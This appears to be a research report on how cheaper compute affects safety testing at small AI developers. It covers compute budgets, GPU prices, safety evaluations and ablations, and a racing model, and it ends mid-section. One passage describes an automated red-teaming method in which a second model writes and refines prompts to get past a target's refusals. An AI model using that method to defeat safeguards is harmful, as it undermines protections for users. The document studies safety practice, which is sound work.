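# How Compute for Experiments Affects Safety Work at Small AI Developers

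## What an iteration budget is and what counts as safety work

Compute, the processing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models, is one of the main costs of building them. A small developer, meaning a team that trains or substantially modifies models on a small fraction of the largest laboratories' compute, can pay for only so many training and test runs before it has to release a model or stop. When compute gets cheaper, the same team may be able to afford twice as many runs. It might use the extra compute to check more carefully whether its model will help people do harm, or it might put all of it into capability runs, which are meant to make a model more able, faster or cheaper.

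Many teams of this size publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, notes that developers cannot recall such models after release and that the models' safeguards are easier to remove. Testing before release therefore matters more than it would for a model that stays on its developer's servers.

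### How a model is built, and where the experiments come in

A language model begins as a large set of numbers, called parameters, whose values are not yet useful. In pretraining, the developer feeds it an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a better one. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example conversations. It often continues with training on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. During training, the team saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. The team releases the model by making one of the last checkpoints available to others.

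Before any of this, the team has to choose its data, its design and dozens of settings, and reasoning alone seldom settles those choices. So it runs ablations, which are controlled comparisons of runs that differ in one choice. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, made SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The main set-up for the team's ablations was a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 45 billion tokens, whereas SmolLM3 itself was trained on 11 trillion. Each run in this set-up took about a day and a half on a machine with eight H100 chips, or roughly 290 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour). The team ran more than 100 ablations. Its first fine-tuning experiments, after pretraining, took only 30 to 90 minutes each on one such machine, or 4 to 12 GPU-hours.

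Developers run tests whenever they have to choose between checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. For the larger model, the team ran supervised fine-tuning four times in parallel with different learning rates. That took 36 hours, and evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints took about 12 more. A figure for pretraining alone leaves out the time and compute that these repeated tests require.

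The SmolLM3 team guided its post-training with nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring. They covered areas such as competition mathematics, programming, tool use and long documents, but none tested for harmful behaviour. Someone at Hugging Face may still have looked for it, but the results guiding the day-to-day work came from these nine benchmarks.

### The iteration budget

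An iteration budget is the number and size of training and test runs a team can complete before it must release or stop.

The final run is the training run that produces the released model. Its compute is part of research compute, which is all the compute a developer uses to develop models, including experiments, synthetic data and failed runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that final runs made up less than half of research compute spending at the three companies it examined.

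Total funding is a poor guide too. The research group Epoch AI broke down the 2025 accounts of two Chinese companies and found that research compute made up about 45% of expenses at MiniMax and 59% at Z.ai. The rest went to staff, serving customers and other costs.

Two hypothetical teams each have $60,000 for compute and pay $2 per GPU-hour, so each can buy 30,000 GPU-hours. Team A pretrains its own model. Its final run needs 24,000 GPU-hours and each experiment needs 300, which leaves enough for 20 experiments. Team B fine-tunes somebody else's model. Its final run needs 3,000 GPU-hours and each experiment needs 30, which leaves enough for 900 experiments, an iteration budget 45 times as large as Team A's.

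A team that has M dollars and pays p per GPU-hour can run (M/p − F)/c experiments, where F is the GPU-hours for its final run and c is the GPU-hours for each experiment. If the price halves, Team B goes from 900 experiments to 1,900, just over double. Team A goes from 20 to 120, six times as many, because its final run had used most of its compute. This assumes Team A keeps its final run the same size. If it instead extended the run to 54,000 GPU-hours, it would get a bigger or longer-trained model but still have only 20 experiments. So a fall in price doesn't determine how much the number of experiments rises, or what they are for.

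Staff time sets a separate limit. If Team B has two engineers who together can set up and interpret three runs a day, 900 runs would take 300 working days, and cheaper compute would change little. The SmolLM3 team faced a similar limit. By Hugging Face's own account, the team had a tight deadline and rushed into post-training before it had built many of its tests, one of which was ready only a few days before release. The team was short of time and attention, which more GPU-hours would not have supplied.

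### Three kinds of small developer

The largest group is probably teams that fine-tune models made by others. VibeThinker-3B, for instance, is a version of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-3B that its makers tuned for step-by-step reasoning. Experiments can be very cheap for these teams. At the $2 per H100-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use in their estimate, the fine-tuning runs of 4 to 12 GPU-hours described above cost $8 to $24. These teams inherit whatever safety training the original model had, and can damage it without meaning to, so their natural safety question is whether the new version still refuses requests that the original refused.

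Other teams, such as Hugging Face and the Allen Institute, pretrain their own small models. Each experiment costs far more than fine-tuning, but these teams control the pretraining data, so they can study questions that a fine-tuning team cannot, such as what happens if a model is never trained on certain material.

Some mid-sized companies spend over $100 million a year on research compute. Denain and Wu put MiniMax at $141 million and Z.ai at $216 million over recent twelve-month periods. These companies are small only relative to developers like OpenAI, which spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024 by the same research group's estimate. MiniMax's spending is around 3% of that figure and Z.ai's around 4%. Both companies have more paying customers, shareholders and staff than the other teams.

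Evidence about one kind need not hold for the others. If a fine-tuning experiment costs $20, price is unlikely to stop a team from running a safety test, so a price cut might do nothing. The same cut could determine whether a pretraining team runs a comparison at all. The available evidence is also biased, because the best-documented small developers are not typical. The Allen Institute and Hugging Face publish their methods in great detail because openness is part of their purpose, while MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

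### Four terms for safety work

A safety evaluation is a repeatable test of whether a model can or does behave harmfully. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, ran one on twelve checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They gave each checkpoint harmful requests from two public collections, took one response per request, and had another AI model label the responses safe or unsafe. On SORRY-Bench, 39.0% of the base model's responses were unsafe. The rate for the "Instruct" version was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% at the end of training, two stages later. With only one response per request, such a small increase may mean little. On the other collection, AILuminate, the rate rose from 4.8% to 9.8% over the same two stages, which is harder to dismiss. A developer that tests only the last checkpoint won't notice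 that an earlier one was safer.

That was a third-party evaluation because the testers work at Cognizant, a separate company. Testing by the model's own developer is first-party evaluation. An agent evaluation tests a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor.

Red-teaming is an adaptive search, by people or software, for inputs or conditions that make a model fail. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". One automated method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, uses a second language model to write a prompt meant to get past the target's refusals, then explore several ways of refining it. Red-teaming differs from an evaluation because each attempt depends on the result of the last one. If somebody saves the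 successful prompts and runs the same list against other models, the list becomes a safety evaluation. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automated methods make the two harder to distinguish.

A safety ablation is an ablation whose measured outcome is harmful, dishonest or insecure behaviour. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same amount of text. They trained one on unfiltered data and others on data from which they had removed documents touching on biology with possible use in weapons. The stricter filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models had much less knowledge of this material and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it to them, though they could still use such information when a prompt supplied it. The team measured knowledge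 rather than behaviour, but the comparison still counts as a safety ablation because they did so in order to prevent harmful help.

The researchers stopped training each model well before it could compete with others of its size and used the remaining compute for more filtering experiments. They worked at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute and had no product to sell, so their choice is weak evidence of what a company would do.

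A model card is a document published with a model that describes its training, tests, uses and limits. In the card for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, Google DeepMind warned that revisions in the following months might be able to give novices dangerous help. A card is a record of safety work rather than the work itself, so a team can run tests without publishing anything, or publish a long card based on very few tests.

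### Hard cases

A benchmark's label doesn't determine whether it counts as safety work. Hugging Face labels one of the nine SmolLM3 benchmarks, MixEval Hard, "Alignment". In AI safety, that word usually means getting a model to pursue the goals its operators intend, but tests with that label often measure how good people think the model is as an assistant.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used data to try to distinguish safety progress from general capability gains. They combined 26 chat models' results on ordinary ability tests into a single capability score per model, then checked how closely that score tracked the models' results on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2% with the capability score, compared with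 an average correlation of 67.5% among ordinary ability tests. They call it safetywashing when such gains are presented as safety progress. In newer results for AI agents, however, from *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between capability and a misalignment measure shrank from −0.45 to −0.16 as the sample grew from 21 models to 40, and models with similar general scores differed in safety.

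Correlations of this kind show whether a safety score would have improved anyway as models got better, which is the right thing to know when judging progress. They are less useful for deciding whether a team did safety work at all. For that, it is better to count a run as safety work if it measures whether the model can or does act harmfully, regardless of why the team did it or what they called it.

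A test of whether a model refuses to write malicious software counts as safety work even if the company runs it only because a bank won't buy the model otherwise. The motive helps predict whether the company would run the test without the bank, but it doesn't change what the company learns. If the bank complained instead that the model refuses too many harmless requests, a test of that complaint would measure usefulness and wouldn't count. Many refusal tests include both harmful and harmless requests, and only the part with harmful requests counts.

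Reliability tests are harder to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice among the risks of current systems, so testing for them is arguably safety work. But nearly every capability run also aims to make a model right more often. Ren and colleagues show that the choice of measure can matter a great deal. They compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its actual rate of correct answers. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. A test of overconfidence can therefore count as safety work where a test of accuracy should not, and any total that includes reliability tests should also be reported without them.

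Filtering training data can serve both capability and safety, since the same pass may remove duplicates, junk and harmful material. If a team filters for quality and happens to remove some dangerous text, that is capability work with an incidental safety benefit. Filtering becomes safety work when its purpose is to prevent harm, and a safety ablation when someone also trains a model without the filter and compares the two models for harm. The ablation takes far more computation than the filtering. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, running the classifier that reviewed suspect documents took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train a model, while measuring the filter's effect required training whole extra models.

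The last case is a capability test used to detect dangerous knowledge. WMDP-Bio is a set of multiple-choice biology questions that stands in for knowledge useful in making weapons. More capable models know more of the answers, so by correlation alone it looks like a capability test. Ren and colleagues reversed the scale so that ignorance scores high, and found a correlation of −87.5% with general capability. WMDP-Bio still counts as safety work because it is used to reveal danger. *Deep Ignorance* uses it to measure both capability and danger. The team trained its models only until they could reach 50% on WMDP-Bio, taking that score as a sign that they had learned enough to be worth studying, and then used the same questions to see what filtering had removed.

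### Four meanings of "more safety work"

Even when people agree on what counts as safety work, "more" of it can mean a greater amount of work, more money spent on it, a larger share of the budget, or greater coverage per release (how much safety testing each released model receives). These measures can move in opposite directions, as they might if the price of compute halved while a growing team raised its compute budget and released models more often.

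| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Price per GPU-hour | $2 | $1 |
| Compute budget | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| GPU-hours bought | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Safety testing done | 500 GPU-hours | 1,200 GPU-hours |
| Money spent on safety testing | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| Share of compute budget | 5% | 4% |
| Models released | 2 | 6 |
| Safety testing per release | 250 GPU-hours | 200 GPU-hours |

The team could truthfully announce that it had more than doubled its safety testing, even though safety's share of the budget had fallen and each model got a fifth less testing than before. The amount of testing per model matters most to someone who downloads one of the six models. Safety's share of the budget is a better measure of the team's priorities.

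GPU-hours are still a crude unit, since a more efficient test may find the same faults in half the time. Coverage can also mean the range of harms a developer looks for. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) takes that approach, scoring 186 reports that developers published with their models on seven kinds of social impact, including bias, privacy and environmental harm. Scores like these leave out tests that a team ran but didn't report.

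## How developers divide compute between experiments and final runs

A developer pays for a safety test whether or not it publishes the result, so its compute accounts could include work that never appeared in a model card. Few developers release these accounts. The most useful come from three companies that reported or leaked their yearly totals and two open developers that published their GPU use. These accounts roughly indicate how much compute a small developer has for experiments of any kind, and rental prices since 2023 help show whether that amount has grown.

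### A year of spending at three companies

The estimates by Denain and Wu set the cost of final runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai against about a year of research compute.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
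| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their listing documents, but the shares are estimates. Denain and Wu began with the number of arithmetic operations that went into training each released model, which they took mostly from Epoch AI's database. They then converted operations into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

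Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed a run achieves in practice. A run of 10^24 operations on H800 chips, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, needs about 1.1 million GPU-hours at 25% utilisation and costs $2.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Denain and Wu didn't know the true utilisation or price, so they assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. The same run costs $1.2 million at the favourable end of both ranges and $5.6 million at the unfavourable end. They drew 50,000 random combinations of such values to get a central estimate and an interval around it. They also matched each period's spending to models released one quarter later, because companies pay for training before they release the models.

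The assumed utilisation looks about right for pretraining. Hugging Face's announcement of its model, *SmolLM3* (2025), gives the training time as 24 days on 384 H100s, which implies utilisation of roughly 25% by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The assumption is more doubtful for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that stage generating text, which uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu put utilisation for reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, and the lower range would make those runs considerably more expensive.

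MiniMax's share for final runs depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. The company hasn't disclosed enough to calculate the model's training compute, so Denain and Wu estimated a cost of $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. The top of that interval is more than a third of MiniMax's total spending on research compute. Without the Hailuo models, the share for final runs drops from 22.6% to 12.2%, with an interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is probably too low, because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts Hailuo's experiments in the total.

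The OpenAI figure has different weak points. Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of the year was a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and $5 billion in all. Three years would raise the total to $6 billion and lower the share for final runs to 8%, so the share depends little on this guess. It depends more on the cost of GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, again at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Those ranges put the cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion.

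A smaller problem is that Z.ai's total covers fees to outside compute services but not the hardware it owns. Another is that the shares measure spending rather than computation. Experiments tend to waste more chip time than final runs, through failed jobs and waiting between runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending. Still, none of this makes it likely that final runs took most of the money at any of the three developers.

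Denain and Wu found at best weak evidence that smaller companies use a smaller share of their compute for experiments, even though these companies can copy what the leaders have already found to work. MiniMax used a larger share for final runs than OpenAI did, but most of the difference disappears when its video models are excluded, and Z.ai's share was about the same as OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that copying has not let such companies do without costly experiments. All three companies look more like the hypothetical Team B described earlier, whose final run took a tenth of its compute, than like Team A, whose final run took four-fifths.

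### SmolLM3's budget

A team that pretrains one small model has much less compute to spare for experiments. Hugging Face published the GPU-hours it used to pretrain SmolLM3, including a shorter "mid-training" stage in which the team trained the model to handle longer text and reason step by step.

| Work | GPUs and days | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 384 for 30 days | 276,480 | 63.2% |
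| Ablations for pretraining | 192 for 15 days | 69,120 | 15.8% |
| Ablations for mid-training | 192 for 10 days | 46,080 | 10.5% |
| Restart and debugging | 384 for 3 days, 192 for 4 days | 46,080 | 10.5% |
| Total | | 437,760 | 100% |

At $2 per GPU-hour, the whole budget comes to about $876,000, including $323,000 for work outside the main run. The team ran more than 100 ablations, which used an average of at most 1,152 GPU-hours each. That is about four times as many as a run in the team's main set-up used, because the team also ran some ablations on the full-size model.

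The last row of the table shows compute the team hadn't planned to use. A problem forced the team to restart after training on 1 trillion tokens, and recovering used as much compute as all the mid-training ablations. Hugging Face advises other teams to budget for the main run, the ablations and "a buffer for surprises". A team without that buffer has to take compute for unexpected problems from its remaining experiments or the final run.

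Hugging Face's text gives 20 days for the pretraining ablations, but its table gives 15. Using the 20-day figure would add five days on 192 GPUs, or 23,040 GPU-hours, and lower the main run's share to 60%.

### Why the shares differ so much

The main run took 63% of SmolLM3's compute, while final runs took 10% to 23% of research compute at the three companies. Most of that gap is probably because the accounts cover different work. Hugging Face counted the work on one model, which it released. The companies' totals cover a year of work on every model, including those they abandoned or never meant to release. If Hugging Face's total had included two failed projects of the same size, SmolLM3's main run would have been 21% of it, close to MiniMax's share.

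Hugging Face's budget also leaves out some earlier and later work. The team already had a working recipe from an earlier model, SmolLM2, and the experiments behind that recipe belong to an older budget. The table excludes post-training, although the team ran extensive ablations there too and used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to generate some of the training data. A company's research compute would normally include all of that. On the other hand, the 30 days for the main run include downtime. Counting only the 24 days of actual training would cut the main run's share to about half.

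*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives figures from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that cover more of the process, following Olmo 3 from pretraining through reinforcement learning. Experiments, failed runs and ablations took 82.2% of the compute, leaving 17.8% for the final runs. That split is within the companies' range even though it covers a single family of models, so the difference between measuring one model and measuring a year of spending can't be the whole explanation. The amount of post-training included in the figures also seems to matter a great deal. Post-training Olmo 3's reasoning models took 17 times as much energy as post-training the versions that answer directly, mostly because of the text the models generated during reinforcement learning.

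Ai2's older models needed less experimentation. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), which covers a series of models with up to 13 billion active parameters, reports that development had about 50% of the environmental impact of training. Morrison and colleagues compare their 82.2% of total compute directly with that 50% and call it an increase of roughly 65%. But if the 50% is relative to training, as the wording suggests, development was a third of the two combined, and its share has grown about two and a half times. Either way, the share grew as Ai2 did more post-training. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests during post-training, so more of the experiments now happen at a stage where a safety test would be informative.

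The cost a developer quotes for a model can leave out most of what it spent on development. Ettinger and colleagues priced the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model at $2.75 million, for about 56 days on 1,024 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining and the stages right after it took 47 of those days, and post-training took 9. They say the figure mostly reflects applying a recipe they had already settled on. If $2.75 million were the 17.8% that Morrison and colleagues leave for final runs, the whole project would have cost about $15 million. This estimate is rough because the $2.75 million excludes the smaller model and includes repeated post-training runs that Morrison and colleagues may count as development.

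### Whether compute has become cheaper

The H100 has been a standard training chip since 2023, so its rental price is a reasonable guide to what small developers pay. Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, a history of the early market, reports that the first rentals were about $4.70 an hour and that prices peaked at more than $8 in the rush that followed. Prices then fell a long way, though how far depends on how a team rents.

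The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks short-term and contract GPU prices. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines prices from large clouds, smaller providers and marketplaces, and gives the most weight to the large clouds. The firm also surveys buyers and sellers about contracts.

| Period | Composite index, H100 | One-year contracts, H100 |
|---|---|---|
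| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Last quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

From late 2023 to March 2026, the composite index fell by 58%, but the middle of the contract range fell by only about a fifth. Teams that could commit for a year had already been paying far less than the headline price, so they gained less when it fell. They were also the teams affected when prices rebounded. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contract prices rose 38%, from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, as demand for chips to run AI models outgrew supply.

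During that shortage, GPUs were hard to find as well as expensive. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU, and that half the providers it asked could not supply 64 H100s or H200s. Hugging Face had used 192 GPUs for its SmolLM3 ablations and 384 for the main run. A team trying to rent that many at short notice in early 2026 might not have found them at any price it could afford. Smaller labs mostly rent on terms of one to three years, and providers were asking for longer commitments and more money up front.

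GPU rental prices had not returned to the 2025 low by late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares a mid-October transaction price of $2.74 with a median advertised price of $3.53. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median listed price in November at $3.92 on demand and $3.26 for reserved capacity. These measures cover different providers and terms, so comparing them with SemiAnalysis's series can't give a precise rate of change. Pressure on prices showed some signs of easing in early December, when brokers told The Information that some AI startups appeared to have rented too much capacity (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

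Teams that can use weaker chips have cheaper options. Sarı lists the RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, at $0.48 an hour, and older data-centre chips at a median of $1.06, down from $1.77 in October 2024. Fine-tuning small models has therefore probably stayed cheap.

A price change would affect SmolLM3's budget much as it affected Team A's. If GPU prices had been half as high and Hugging Face had kept its spending and its main run the same, it would have had 599,040 GPU-hours for everything else instead of 161,280, or 3.7 times as many. A company that spends 12.3% of its research compute on final runs, as Z.ai did, would get only 2.1 times as many. If a team had planned SmolLM3's budget at $1.70 per GPU-hour and then had to pay $2.35, the same money and main run would have left about 40,000 GPU-hours for other work, a quarter of what it had planned. The same price rise would have reduced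 Z.ai's compute for experiments by about a third. These figures are hypothetical, and a real team might shorten its final run or find more money.

### The price of an hour and the cost of an experiment

The cost of a useful experimental result is the price per GPU-hour, times the GPU-hours per run, times the number of runs the team needs for an answer it can trust. This cost can change even when the hourly price doesn't, because the other two factors can change.

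Better chips reduce the hours a job takes. When the H100 appeared, its selling point was three times the power of its predecessor, the A100, for twice the price. In Sarı's November 2026 figures, the H100 still rents for about twice as much as the A100. If a job runs three times as fast on the H100, it costs about a third less.

Smaller experiments can save far more than any fall in GPU rental prices since 2023. *LinMix* (2026) presents a method for choosing the mix of training data by training many tiny models and using them to predict what will work in a bigger one. A model with 100 million parameters took 1.7 GPU-hours to train, while one with 1 billion took 233. The researchers could therefore train 1,024 small models in fewer GPU-hours than eight large ones.

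Testing changes on small models saves compute only if the results hold for larger ones. Ettinger and colleagues found that small models can do no better than chance on some tasks, and that the differences between them can be hard to tell from noise. To address this, they built a set of tests that groups related tasks, uses more sensitive measures and adds examples where scores were noisy. Hugging Face's rule of thumb is that a team can safely reject a change that hurts a small model, but needs a longer run to confirm one that helps. Developers also use compute on preliminary work and failed jobs. The experiments that *LinMix* reports used about 34,000 GPU-hours, but this additional work brought the project's total to about 51,000.

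Training methods have also become more efficient. The best-documented gain for small developers comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability severalfold, though it describes the evidence as patchy. The gains vary by task. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.8% on a mathematics benchmark, close to the original's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with the original's 71.5%.

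Teams can easily use up such savings on more ambitious training. Ettinger and colleagues made their reinforcement learning four times as fast, but post-training the reasoning models still took 17 times as much energy as post-training the direct-answer ones. So even if a developer gets more from each GPU-hour, a competitive model may still cost more to develop than it did two years earlier.

These savings also don't necessarily carry over to safety ablations. A team can use a model with 30 million parameters to choose between data sources, based on how well the model predicts text. But a model that small is unlikely to follow instructions well enough for the team to test whether it refuses dangerous requests.

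### No separate figure for safety

None of the figures above lists safety work separately. Denain and Wu divide research compute into final runs and everything else. Morrison and colleagues' 82.2% combines experiments, failed runs and ablations. Hugging Face separates ablations from debugging but doesn't divide the ablations by purpose.

According to Hugging Face, the ablations for SmolLM3 used benchmarks of academic knowledge, common sense, science, mathematics and programming, plus one for long documents. The team adopted a change if it improved a target capability, or if it made the model faster, smaller or more stable without reducing performance too much. A change that made the model easier to misuse could have met these criteria. Safety work therefore probably used almost none of the 437,760 GPU-hours, though the table leaves out post-training, where tests of refusals would more naturally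 belong.

Between 77% and 90% of the companies' research compute went to something other than final runs. Safety tests could have been a large part of that or none of it. The figures also wouldn't include some safety work, such as staff time or payments to outside testers.

A developer may have done safety testing even if its compute accounts don't list any, because the testing can use too little compute to notice. For example, testing 50 checkpoints for harmful behaviour at 10 GPU-hours each would take 500 GPU-hours. That is about 0.1% of SmolLM3's compute budget, and far less than the 23,040 GPU-hour difference between Hugging Face's two figures for its pretraining ablations.

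Without a separate figure for safety compute, nobody can calculate what fraction of a small developer's compute goes to safety, or whether that fraction changes with the price. Contract prices fell for two years and then rose by 38% in five months. A developer that recorded its GPU-hours of safety testing for each release throughout that time could check whether testing grew as prices fell and shrank as they rose.

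## Why cheaper compute might lead to more safety work, and why it might not

Developers' accounts don't list safety work separately, so the case that cheaper compute leads to more of it rests mainly on reasoning. It has four premises:

1. Compute limits how much safety work a small developer does.
2. A fall in compute prices makes that work materially cheaper.
3. Developers spend part of what they save on more safety work.
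4. The extra work yields evidence good enough to change a decision, such as whether to release a model.

Cheaper compute could lead to more safety work even if compute never limited a team's testing, because the team could use the money it saves on training runs to hire a tester. But if developers spend none of the savings on safety, there will be no extra safety work, and any extra work does little good if it never changes a decision.

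### Whether compute is the limit

The cost of compute clearly can limit safety work when the experiments are large. O'Brien and colleagues had to train entire extra models to find out what their data filter did, and few small teams can afford that.

Cheaper compute probably wouldn't lead to much more testing of finished models, because this testing already takes little compute. By the rough estimate given earlier, checking 50 checkpoints for harmful behaviour might have taken about 0.1% of SmolLM3's compute budget. A team that skips such a test probably has enough GPU-hours but has nobody who knows what to test for, has no time before the release, or never thought of testing.

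A funder could find out whether a lack of compute limits safety work by giving teams free compute reserved for it. If the teams ran no more safety tests than before, something else was limiting them. Weaker evidence may already exist, since some AI startups had apparently rented more servers than they needed by December 2026. If teams with idle chips test their models no more thoroughly than similar teams without idle chips, compute is probably not the limit.

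### What a price cut does to the cost of a test

The cost of a task is the cost of its compute plus its labour, and a fall in compute prices reduces only the compute cost. The figures below are invented to show the effect of halving the price of compute.

| | Compute before | Labour | Total before | Total after | Price in capability runs, before | Price in capability runs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
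| Capability run | $100,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 | $70,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety test | $2,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | $21,000 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Safety ablation | $100,000 | $5,000 | $105,000 | $55,000 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The safety test gets 5% cheaper in dollars, while the capability run gets 42% cheaper. The team now gives up nearly a third of a capability run to pay for the test, up from less than a fifth.

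Unlike the test, the safety ablation becomes cheaper relative to a capability run when compute prices fall. The team repeats a training run with one data filter removed and reuses its existing code, so the ablation needs little labour. A cut in compute prices saves a larger percentage on tasks where compute is a larger share of the cost. That share is 9% for the test, 83% for the capability run and 95% for the ablation. If the ablation needed $20,000 of labour, it would cost the same as a capability run both before and after the price cut. If it also needed people to grade thousands of answers, it would become relatively more expensive, as the test did.

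Cheaper compute may therefore make ablations materially cheaper, but not most tests. AI agents could change this by writing tests and reading the results. That would replace some of the labour with compute, so the cost of a test would follow the price of compute more closely. Settling the question would require real bills that give both the staff hours and the GPU-hours for each test.

### Where the saving goes

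Suppose a team spends its entire annual budget of $710,000 on five capability runs and five safety tests, at the prices in the table. If the price of compute halves, the same work costs $455,000. Only $5,000 of the $255,000 saved comes from the tests, but the team could use the savings to pay for 12 more tests. Economists call this the income effect: when something a buyer uses gets cheaper, the buyer can afford more of everything. It is the best reason to expect more safety testing, and it applies even if the tests barely get cheaper.

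The substitution effect works in the opposite direction. Before the price cut, skipping one run freed enough money for more than five tests, but afterwards it frees enough for just over three. A team that was undecided between another run and more tests now has a stronger reason to choose the run.

A lower price can also lead to more use, an effect called rebound, which can offset part or all of the saving. If the team goes from five runs to eight, it has $150,000 left, enough for seven tests, two more than before. With nine runs, it has $80,000 left, enough for only three tests, two fewer than before.

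All this assumes that the team can turn dollars into labour. If it can't hire, and its staff can handle only ten tasks a year, then eight runs leave time for only two tests, however much money it has. A similar problem arises if cheaper compute comes as cloud credits, which can't pay salaries. Credits help with labour-heavy tests only if they replace cash the team would otherwise have spent on compute.

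Even when a team does more tests in total, it may do fewer per release. With eight runs, the team does seven tests instead of five, but if every run leads to a release, each model gets 0.875 tests on average instead of one. Cheaper runs encourage more releases, because a model that wasn't worth making at $120,000 may be worth making at $70,000.

Something like this happened to venture capital when computing got cheaper for startups. Amazon began renting out storage and processing power in 2006, so new internet companies no longer had to buy servers before they knew whether anyone wanted their product. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, compared the sectors that gained most from this with those that gained little. In the first group, first funding rounds shrank by 20% on average, and investors nearly doubled the number of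 new companies they backed each year. They also became less likely to take a seat on a company's board. Established investors changed their behavior too, so newcomers can't explain the whole change.

The extra startups tended to have younger and less experienced founders, who arguably needed more supervision. Ewens and colleagues suggest that accelerators, which mentor many startups at once at low cost, arose partly to provide it. Safety tests that many small developers can share might provide similar oversight of AI models, though an investor supervising a startup is only loosely comparable to a developer testing its own model.

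### What happens when developers compete

Competition may make a team feel that it can't put its savings from cheaper compute into safety, as it could if it had no rivals. Several researchers have tried to work out when this happens.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, if a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

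Take the case where no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The price is an extra ε of disaster risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at

s = μ/(e × n)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster goes from 50% to 80%.

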